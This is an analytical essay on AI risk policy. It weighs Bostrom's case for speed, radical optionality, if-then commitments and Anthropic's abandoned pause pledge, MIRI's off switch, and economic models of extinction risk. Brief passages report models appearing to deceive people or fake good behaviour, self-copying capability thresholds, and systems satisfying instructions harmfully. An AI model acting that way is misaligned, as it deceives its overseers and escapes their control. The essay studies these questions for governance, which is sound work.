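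When Bostrom posted his paper online, the researcher Jan Kulveit raised a similar objection, that the analysis ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform a decision whoever makes it, and that the actual decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This reasonably defends doing the calculation, but it does not give a company permission to act on the result. A majority vote would not settle the matter either, because healthy people could outvote dying people who would not survive the delay.

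### People who do not exist yet

The most serious objection is that the calculation counts only people already alive. Bostrom remarks that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. That is true of each person now living, but their descendants would outlive them, while a failed launch would leave no descendants.

For someone who gives future generations equal weight, m in the condition for waiting becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, instead of the yearly death rate. If that chance is 0.1% and research again cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, the break-even launch risk is about 1%, compared with 20% when only existing people count.

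Bostrom himself is well known for arguing, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. If a good future would last a billion years, raising humanity's chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least 10 million years. Häggström quotes a later paper in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at no less than a hundred times the value of a million lives.

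The earlier and later papers do not contradict each other, because they count different people. Most readers will care about both groups to some extent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected online that an earlier generation using this reasoning would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. The calculation justifies a gamble only if the chance of success is at least about 3%, so it would have ruled out some of these gambles. But a generation that accepted a 90% risk would probably have died out, and nobody alive today would have been born.

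Bostrom answered that voters and governments give little weight to people in the distant future and spend much more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or climate change. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Habryka countered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He expected almost any politician to be horrified by a world in which everyone lived happily but could have no children, though this would not count as a loss under Bostrom's model.

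Counting only the years that existing people would live leaves out their other wishes about the future. Bostrom argues that older people's concern for their grandchildren roughly balances younger people's concern for their parents, but this applies only to relatives who are already alive. Someone who wants great-grandchildren has a reason to avoid extinction that no opposing concern cancels out.

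Häggström accuses Bostrom of inconsistency because the paper considers only existing people and disclaims any policy recommendation, but also says without qualification that surgery is the right comparison and offers a slogan in favour of speed. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom called that plausible. Bostrom said he would not claim that considering only existing people is correct, but that this perspective might be one part of a sounder view, like a party in a "moral parliament".

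The outcome would depend heavily on how such a parliament weighed the views. If it added up the lives at stake under each one, the billions of years in *Astronomical Waste* would outweigh everyone now living, even if its members thought that view was probably wrong, and Bostrom's case for speed would have almost no influence. His case would have some influence if each view had a fixed share of the votes, and the likely compromise would be a launch risk between the 1% and the 20% that the same formula gives for the two views.

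## The case for building the power to act without yet using it

People who disagree about how much harm a delay would do can still agree to prepare for one. A government with the staff, information and legal powers to restrict AI can leave them unused for years, but one without them may be unable to restrict AI competently when it needs to. Winter and Bullock base their strategy, radical optionality, on this difference. Governments would wait to regulate and companies would keep deploying AI while officials learned to regulate well.

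### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They also assume that nobody yet knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them, that a technology so important to national security will need some government oversight, and that governments take years to build the capacity for it.

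The strategy depends most on the last assumption. If an agency could hire experts and learn to test models within weeks, it could wait until the danger appeared to start. Someone could accept all four assumptions and still want guardrails now, since uncertainty about the best rule does not make it safe to wait for a better one.

Example B shows roughly what preparation is worth. Suppose an unprepared government that waits has an even chance of learning whether the technology is dangerous, and a 40% chance of losing the ability to impose the guardrail in time. Its expected loss from waiting is about 19, so it should impose the guardrail now and accept a loss of 10. Now suppose preparation would make it certain to learn the truth and cut the chance of losing that ability to 5%. The expected loss from waiting would fall to about 3, so waiting would become the better choice and preparation would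 be worth up to 7. But if the chance of losing that ability fell only to 30%, the expected loss from waiting would still be 12.7. The government should then impose the guardrail at once, and it would have gained nothing by preparing to wait.

### What governments would build

Each of Winter and Bullock's measures keeps a different choice open.

| Measure | What it involves | Choice it keeps open |
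|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks | Making the best of those plans compulsory |
| **Reporting** | Developers send sensitive information, such as test results, to an agency | Restricting a particular model before it does harm |
| **Evaluations and audits** | Government and independent experts test models and check developers' claims | Acting without relying on the developer's word |
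| **Security standards** | Developers protect model weights and research secrets from theft | Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Developers may not punish employees who report serious dangers | Responding to a danger that a company has kept quiet |
| **Technical hiring** | Agencies recruit people who understand the most advanced models | Writing and enforcing a rule at short notice |
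| **Flexible legal authority** | An agency can update definitions, and some rules apply only after a stated trigger | Changing which systems a rule covers as AI changes |
| **Restraint in overriding state laws** | Congress leaves state AI laws alone until it has a federal rule to replace them | Regulating through the states if Congress does nothing |

A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, shows why advocates of this approach want agencies to define which models a law covers. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, but legislators would have had to pass a new bill.

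Whistleblower protection matters because a dangerous act may be legal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning. California's law on advanced AI protects only certain employees who work on catastrophic risks. A federal bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law.

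Winter and Bullock claim that these measures cost taxpayers money but barely slow innovation. Their claim is convincing for reporting, since a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. AI companies suggested changes to the rule but did not object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock accept that audits are a heavier burden.

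The claim is weakest for security. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary standards, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, doubts that such standards would be enough against state-backed attackers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models from them within about two years except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by giving security so much priority that the effect was similar. A standard that doesn't slow development much may stop ordinary thieves and still leave a government unable to keep a dangerous model from a determined foreign state.

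### A 5% chance of doing some good

Winter and Bullock also argue, much more boldly, that even if the money for a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

Suppose the measure costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of success. Success would have to be worth $20 billion for the measure to break even, and $20 trillion for the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost. "Some positive effect" could be worth far less than either. For example, if a good transition to advanced AI were worth $1,000 trillion more than a bad one, and success raised the probability of a good one by one in a million, success would be worth $1 billion. The expected benefit would then be $50 million, a twentieth of the cost.

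With the same stakes, the measure would break even if success improved the odds by one in 50,000. A competent testing agency might well do that, but somebody has to argue that it would, because the importance of AI isn't evidence of how much a particular agency can change the outcome.

The claim also assumes that a failed measure does no harm. If a measure had a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal damage, its expected benefit would be zero before counting its cost, however high the stakes. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but governments can't always recognise them beforehand.

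People with opposite aims could use the same reasoning. A supporter of a ban could claim a 5% chance that it would prevent extinction, and an opponent could claim a 5% chance that faster development would cure ageing. When some scholars argue for precaution on the grounds that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, Winter and Bullock reply that AI's benefits may be just as infinite, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Their own 5% is open to a similar reply. They can answer that a ban would sacrifice innovation while their measures cost only money, but then their argument depends on how little the measures slow innovation rather than on the 5%.

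The claim also can't help a government choose between measures, because nearly all of them have some small chance of helping. Experts are scarce even when money is not, and so is legislators' time. A preview of the essay called for spending "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". The published version, as quoted by Jack Clark in *Import AI 456*, calls for an "extraordinary" amount. Neither amount is necessary to the argument, since preparation was worthwhile in example B with ordinary numbers.

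### Fixing the trigger in advance

A government that has prepared still has to decide when to act. An if-then commitment can make that decision easier. It is a promise made in advance to apply a stated safeguard once a stated capability or warning sign appears. As Karnofsky describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to add them.

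People can support such a promise without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks it will be 30 years before AI helps anyone build a biological weapon gives up little by promising strict safeguards if it does. The promise also sets the standard before the company has a finished model it wants to sell. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would adopt something similar.

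But people may change the trigger when they reach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or pretend to behave well. Models have since done such things, but developers have not paused. The post concludes that developers should act as if they had made the promise.

A trigger set in advance may turn out to be a bad one. Anthropic once planned to strengthen its safeguards when a model could copy itself and operate independently. In 2024 it decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, would not require stronger safeguards, and made them a reason for further testing instead. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that revises a trigger has learned something or is avoiding an expensive promise.

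### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, required stricter safeguards at higher levels of capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities grew faster than the company's ability to comply.

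This pledge always had an exception, although many people took it as unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception grew. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

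In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pledge. The company's main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards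 seemed impossible for one company alone.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy also gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop, and he saw that risk put pressure on its risk assessments. He feared that if Anthropic paused on ambiguous evidence, most people would think it was crying wolf.

By 2026 the thresholds had come much closer, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next ones within two years. Competition was an older problem, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery either. A promise to pause is easy to keep while the trigger is remote, but the company has the strongest reason to abandon it when the trigger is near and the promise would start to matter.

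The new policy keeps two narrower promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race if even one such competitor can't make that argument. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may still pause whenever it thinks it should. Its later 14-day wait shows that a company can hold back without a pledge, but outsiders can't count on restraint that depends on the company's judgement at the time.

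In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. The same critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what. He acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

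Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome its new reports on the overall risk from its models, due every three to six months. But Anthropic still largely assesses itself and must get outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They also think that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

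This experience is a good argument for putting if-then commitments into law. A legal trigger would also bind a careful company's domestic rivals, so the company would not fall behind them by obeying, though it could still fall behind foreign competitors. Legislators can repeal or postpone a law too, but they have to do so publicly, and a company can't do it alone.

A law would still have to deal with ambiguous evidence. It could require a safeguard only once tests show that a model is dangerous, or require one unless tests show that it isn't. Anthropic took the second approach to the risk of biological weapons in May 2025. It added filters and stronger security, at what it calls a reasonable cost, and kept selling the models. This approach works better for cheap safeguards than for a pause, which could halt a harmless system for years.

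### An off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, also wants governments to build the power to stop dangerous AI projects before they agree to use it. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls this power an "off switch". It would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down such projects anywhere in the world and to check that nobody has secretly continued.

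The reasoning is close to Winter and Bullock's. Building the system could take years, and countries can start before they agree that a halt is necessary. An AI disaster might later persuade them to pause. MIRI adds that they might have to act sooner, because a catastrophe could come without warning.

But an off switch would restrict much more than radical optionality would. Governments would track advanced computer chips and limit their use. They might also restrict the publication of research that makes AI cheaper to build, and steer leading researchers towards safer work. MIRI thinks chips are a promising place to start because few suppliers make them, but it thinks this advantage would shrink if the industry spread. Governments that wait could therefore lose the chance to build the switch, too.

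MIRI's technical governance team expects people to use the switch, probably to halt frontier development for a long time, and believes every other course carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning such development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of being adopted soon, but they still want supporters of a ban to back their own measures as a first step.

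MIRI seems optimistic in considering it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology. Anyone who thinks a halt would be a disaster has a reason to oppose an off switch that its designers expect to use, since having one makes a halt easier. Radical optionality isn't neutral either, because it would leave governments much better informed but includes no worldwide system for stopping AI development. A government that followed it might conclude that a halt was necessary but have no way to enforce one.

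### Power that nobody uses, or that someone misuses

The power to act prevents a catastrophe only if the government uses it. The well-prepared government in example B is certain to learn the truth and has only a 5% chance of losing its option to act, so its expected loss from waiting was about 3. If it fails to act in half the cases in which it learns of a danger and still could, the loss rises to about 21, twice the cost of imposing the guardrail at the start. Waiting is better only if the government acts in at least four out of five such cases.

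Bullock (2026) concedes that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. An if-then rule may settle some of these disagreements in advance, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the evidence will often be unclear. Governments can also lose the power to act. The Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect, because officials abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

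The opposite worry is that governments will use their new powers too readily or for the wrong ends. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers for this reason, although they recognise that a sudden catastrophe would require quick executive action. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. The same powers could be vital in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock's remedies include oversight by elected officials and a law allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

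They argue that their measures are hard to abuse because being good at testing models gives an agency little power over citizens. Clark supports all their recommendations but is less sure that they are hard to abuse, because a determined government can turn a modest power into a far more forceful one than its drafters imagined. He works for Anthropic, which such powers would affect, but that does not make him wrong.

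Measures that are easy for companies to accept may also take the place of stronger ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion estimated that people working on AI safety had moved about 60% of their talent and funding into testing models and developing if-then commitments, when they could have campaigned for direct limits on the computing power used in training. Another participant thought this overstated the shift. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political appetite for limits on training, but more for rules based on things like testing and transparency.

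If he is right, campaigners gave up little by asking for less. But Winter and Bullock report that even a federal bill requiring evaluations of advanced models has had no serious chance of passing, although the companies, civil society groups and the Trump administration all say they want more testing.

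## How much an uncertain catastrophe should count

The examples so far used invented losses, such as the 400 in example B. A government using real figures would have to put a value on the lives that might be lost, and decide what to do if it cannot estimate the chance of those deaths.

### The value of a statistical life

Government agencies already value lives when they write safety rules, by estimating how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that amount the value of a statistical life. US agencies infer it mainly from the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous work. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, airbags cost Americans about $6 billion and save about 5,000 lives a year.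 That is $1.2 million per life, well below the $10 million in the example above.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They consider a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and assume that it would lower the chance of such an event by 0.1 percentage points. The sum runs as follows:

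1. The event would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

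The programme would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes the test. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The least certain number is the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Nobody can check that judgement, but the programme would still break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600. Most of the money would go to biosecurity. Work on AI safety and governance would cost up to $10 billion, and a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe would be enough to justify that spending.

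A guardrail that delays a useful technology could cost far more than research does. On the same cautious valuation, a guardrail that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth up to $646 billion to the United States, or about 2% of one year's GDP. To justify a higher cost, its supporters would have to show that it reduced the risk further, or count the benefit to people outside the country.

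Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations because they think counting them would justify too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future people never to exist, even a minuscule reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice today. Governments might have to pay researchers to leave risky fields, build sealed colonies underground and cut Social Security to fund it all, which voters would not accept.

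They also claim that an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures are cheap and each one reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation if it does, for a total risk of 1%. If safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second, either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

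This is plausible for laboratories and monitoring, but less so for the choice between a brief delay and a very long one. In that choice, counting future people lowered the break-even launch risk in Bostrom's formula from 20% to 1%.

### How much extinction risk to accept for growth

If AI also makes people richer, that gain has to be weighed against the risk of deaths. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI system that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up both figures to illustrate the trade-off.

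Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of losing v times consumption. Society should therefore continue as long as 0.01 × v is less than 0.10, and stop when v reaches 10.

As people grow richer, v rises, because additional consumption matters less to them while life stays valuable. How fast v rises depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion that Gollier and colleagues also use. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds much less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

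| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the society should never start, whichever of these values of γ is right.

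When γ is 2, well-being in Jones's formula has a ceiling of 7, the level for someone with infinite wealth. An average American is already at 6. Even infinite wealth for everyone would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, compared with staying at today's living standards.

Longer lives are the exception, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as an extra television does. Jones therefore finds that medical progress can justify large risks. Even if γ is 3, a society should accept a risk of about 25% to halve its death rates. Bostrom's life-expectancy models depend on the same effect. For people with ordinary risk aversion, then, economic growth is a weak reason to gamble on AI, and the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on whether AI would produce this medical progress.

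These are also American figures. When γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of only 2.5 on the same formula, and would run the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%. Poor people have more to gain from growth, so a limit that suits rich countries may be too strict for them.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach similar conclusions about a more extreme case. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They assume that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work and irreversibly takes over the main decisions, and they ask what a planner acting for humanity would pay to make this safer. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal even if the chance of extinction were low, and might prefer never to build such AI if some risk remained. The preference against building reverses only if well-being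 has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. The model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the danger.

### How much to spend against the risk

Jones's second model assumes that people will develop AI anyway. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

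How much a society should spend on reducing a risk depends on the size of the risk, the value of life, and how much safety the money buys. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which people could eliminate. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, if only people now alive count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The figures for risks of 0.5% and 1% in this table are his, and the others come from solving his equation.

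| Extinction risk over ten years | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| **Below about 0.24%** | Nothing |
| **0.5%** | 8.3% |
| **1%** | 15.8% |
| **2%** | About 23% |

Jones also ran the model with many random combinations of assumptions. The spending it justified averaged more than 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in most cases. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is more than 3,000 times what the world spends on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, which Shulman and Thornley estimate at less than $100 million a year.

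It is doubtful that safety researchers could use so much money well, and the model's results depend heavily on how well they could use it. With a 1% risk, the best amount to spend is zero if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the avoidable risk. Nobody has measured how much it would remove. The model is good evidence that a small risk to everyone's life can justify a large budget, but it doesn't show whether there is anything worth spending that budget on. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, though he wrote both papers before the move, according to Platypus Economics.

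### The dismal theorem

All these calculations use a single figure for the chance of catastrophe. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst possible outcomes of climate change could outweigh everything else in such a calculation. His "dismal theorem" concerns "fat tails", meaning that the chance of an outcome shrinks only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

If γ is 2, one extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. Economists calculate the value today of guaranteeing people one more unit in the future by multiplying each of these values by its probability and adding the results. The probabilities here are invented.

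| Consumption falls to | Value of one extra unit | Chance, fat tail | Product | Chance, thin tail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/10** | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| **1/100** | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| **1/1,000** | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

With the thin tail, the products shrink and their sum approaches about 1.1. With the fat tail, they keep growing, so the sum is infinite. In that case, people today should give up almost everything they have to leave a little more for people in the worst futures.

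Weitzman thought fat tails were likely because scientists have to infer the chance of extreme warming from records that contain hardly any extremes. He did not recommend unlimited sacrifice. Setting a minimum level of consumption made the sum finite, but the answer then depended heavily on that minimum, which no data could settle. He concluded that economists should be much less confident in cost-benefit analyses of catastrophes.

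William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the sum is finite. Nordhaus found the second condition implausible because it implies that people would pay any price to avoid even the tiniest chance of total ruin. In fact, people accept small risks of death for modest gains, and economists use those choices to estimate the value of a statistical life. Nordhaus also argued that governments could change course if warming turned out to be severe. In his model, a collapse required extreme warming, extreme damage and a failure to respond.

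The reply about value applies well to AI. In Jones's models, each person's loss from death is large but finite, so the total loss from extinction is finite too. The reply about changing course applies less well, because an AI catastrophe might happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Nordhaus still favoured paying something extra to guard against undiscovered dangers, but he admitted that the difficulty is working out how much, according to Farber's *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022).

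### Rules that do without probabilities

Farber, a legal scholar, asked what a US agency should do when it cannot estimate the probabilities. The 2003 White House guidance then in force called for agencies to describe several plausible scenarios, but it included no method for constructing them or for choosing a policy afterwards.

Maximin is the simplest rule for that choice. In the first table of this report, the worst result of restricting the model is 0 and the worst result of releasing it is −200, so restricting is the maximin choice. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends using the rule for AI and thinks it justifies regulating now instead of waiting for better estimates.

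Cass Sunstein's catastrophic harm precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. Under the mildest, regulators must only take very unlikely catastrophes into account. Under a stronger one, they add a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. Under the strongest, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Sunstein once reserved this version for some situations, and has more recently endorsed maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst case) for catastrophic risks, with limits to keep it sensible.

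Without such limits, maximin leads to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who followed it could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. In the table, maximin would require restricting the model even if the chance of danger were one in a billion and releasing it would lead to a cure for cancer.

Maximin also fails when either choice could lead to catastrophe. Suppose AI might cause human extinction, but might also prevent a pandemic that would otherwise cause it. The worst outcome is then the same whether or not the government restricts AI, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice. A supporter could reply that the first danger is much more likely than the second. That may be true, but it is a claim about probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

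Farber calls maximin a blunt tool and describes a more flexible rule that scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, with a weight α on the worst. In the table, releasing the model scores −200α + 10(1 − α), which is better than restriction if α is below about 4.8%. If the benefit of a safe model were 1,000 instead of 10, release would be better for any α below about 83%. The rule therefore gives weight to lost benefits, which maximin does not.

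But 4.8% is also the break-even chance of danger from the first section, because in a choice this simple α enters the calculation exactly as a probability would. An official who sets α at 10% will make the same decision as one who believes there is a 10% chance of danger. The rule makes clear that the number did not come from evidence, but somebody still has to choose it.

Farber does give a good reason to pick a cautious one. In a well-known experiment, people would rather bet on an urn they know is half red balls and half blue than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. This looks irrational in a laboratory, where the subjects know what the urns could contain. Outside the laboratory, complete disagreement between two expert models is a sign that nobody understands the situation, and the truth may be worse than either predicts.

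### Very small probabilities

Some arguments for precaution apply to any chance of catastrophe above zero. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and point out that experts generally agree the risk is not zero. But almost everything carries some risk, so a duty that applied to every nonzero risk would have no clear limit. Tokson's version requires a "nontrivial" chance of catastrophe. This is more sensible, but someone has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is trivial.

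Ordinary valuation handles very unlikely catastrophes reasonably well. At $7 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is therefore worth about $2.3 million, enough to fund a small research project but not to justify halting an industry.

Tiny chances dominate the calculation when the stakes have no such limit. If it also included a billion times as many future people, the same one-in-a-billion chance would be worth $2,300 trillion, and any policy with a slightly better chance of protecting them would rank above every other use of money. As with Winter and Bullock's 5%, opponents could use the same reasoning to support the reverse policy, so the calculation gives no usable answer. This problem is a reason to prefer arguments like Shulman and Thornley's, which require only that the risk exceed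 some modest level, though it does not show that future people are worth little.

### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

Even that modest level may be impossible to establish. In a 2024 newsletter post, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can work from the frequency of similar events, from a tested theory of how the event would happen, or from personal judgement. There are no past human extinctions to count and no tested theory of how AI would cause one, so forecasters must rely on judgement. They can demonstrate good judgement by predicting common events, but they cannot build a track record on extinction.

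Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws.

Estimates of the risk vary a lot. Jones cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on ordinary questions gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months without closing the gap.

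Prominent people in AI tend to give higher figures. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at around 10%. The article suggests that AI companies may be exaggerating their products' power because they are preparing to sell shares. That is a fair warning about company statements in general, but it fits Hubinger poorly, since he also complained that Anthropic had no plan for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). *We're all going to die?*, an essay on international relations, lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. It accepts such numbers as statements of personal confidence, as long as they aren't read as odds like those in a lottery.

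Tokson thinks forecasters can do better by dividing the question into parts. They can estimate the chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then drives us extinct. Multiplying these gives the overall chance. Each part has some precedent. Programs outplay people at chess, systems have found harmful ways to satisfy their instructions, and humans have wiped out other species.

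The method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it does not make the total precise. If each part could be from 10% to 50%, the total could be from 0.1% to 12.5%. If those were risks over ten years, the best level of spending in Jones's baseline model would range from nothing to about 40% of GDP. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, recommends examining the routes to disaster and the assumptions behind the figures. A government could do this without agreeing on a total.

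The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that not acting also means assuming a probability. With the figures in the first table, leaving the model unrestricted has the higher expected value only if the chance of danger is below 4.8%. A government that declines to estimate the chance and allows the release is acting as if the chance were below 4.8%. If the estimates are too poor to justify restriction, they can't show that it is unnecessary either.

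Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that in a free society the state has to justify interfering with a company, while the company does not have to justify being left alone. On their view, a government can therefore do nothing on principle, without taking a position on the odds. This view is coherent, but it concerns who bears the burden of proof. It would still apply if the estimates were excellent but controversial, and it offers little guidance on how to protect people who never agreed to bear the risk.

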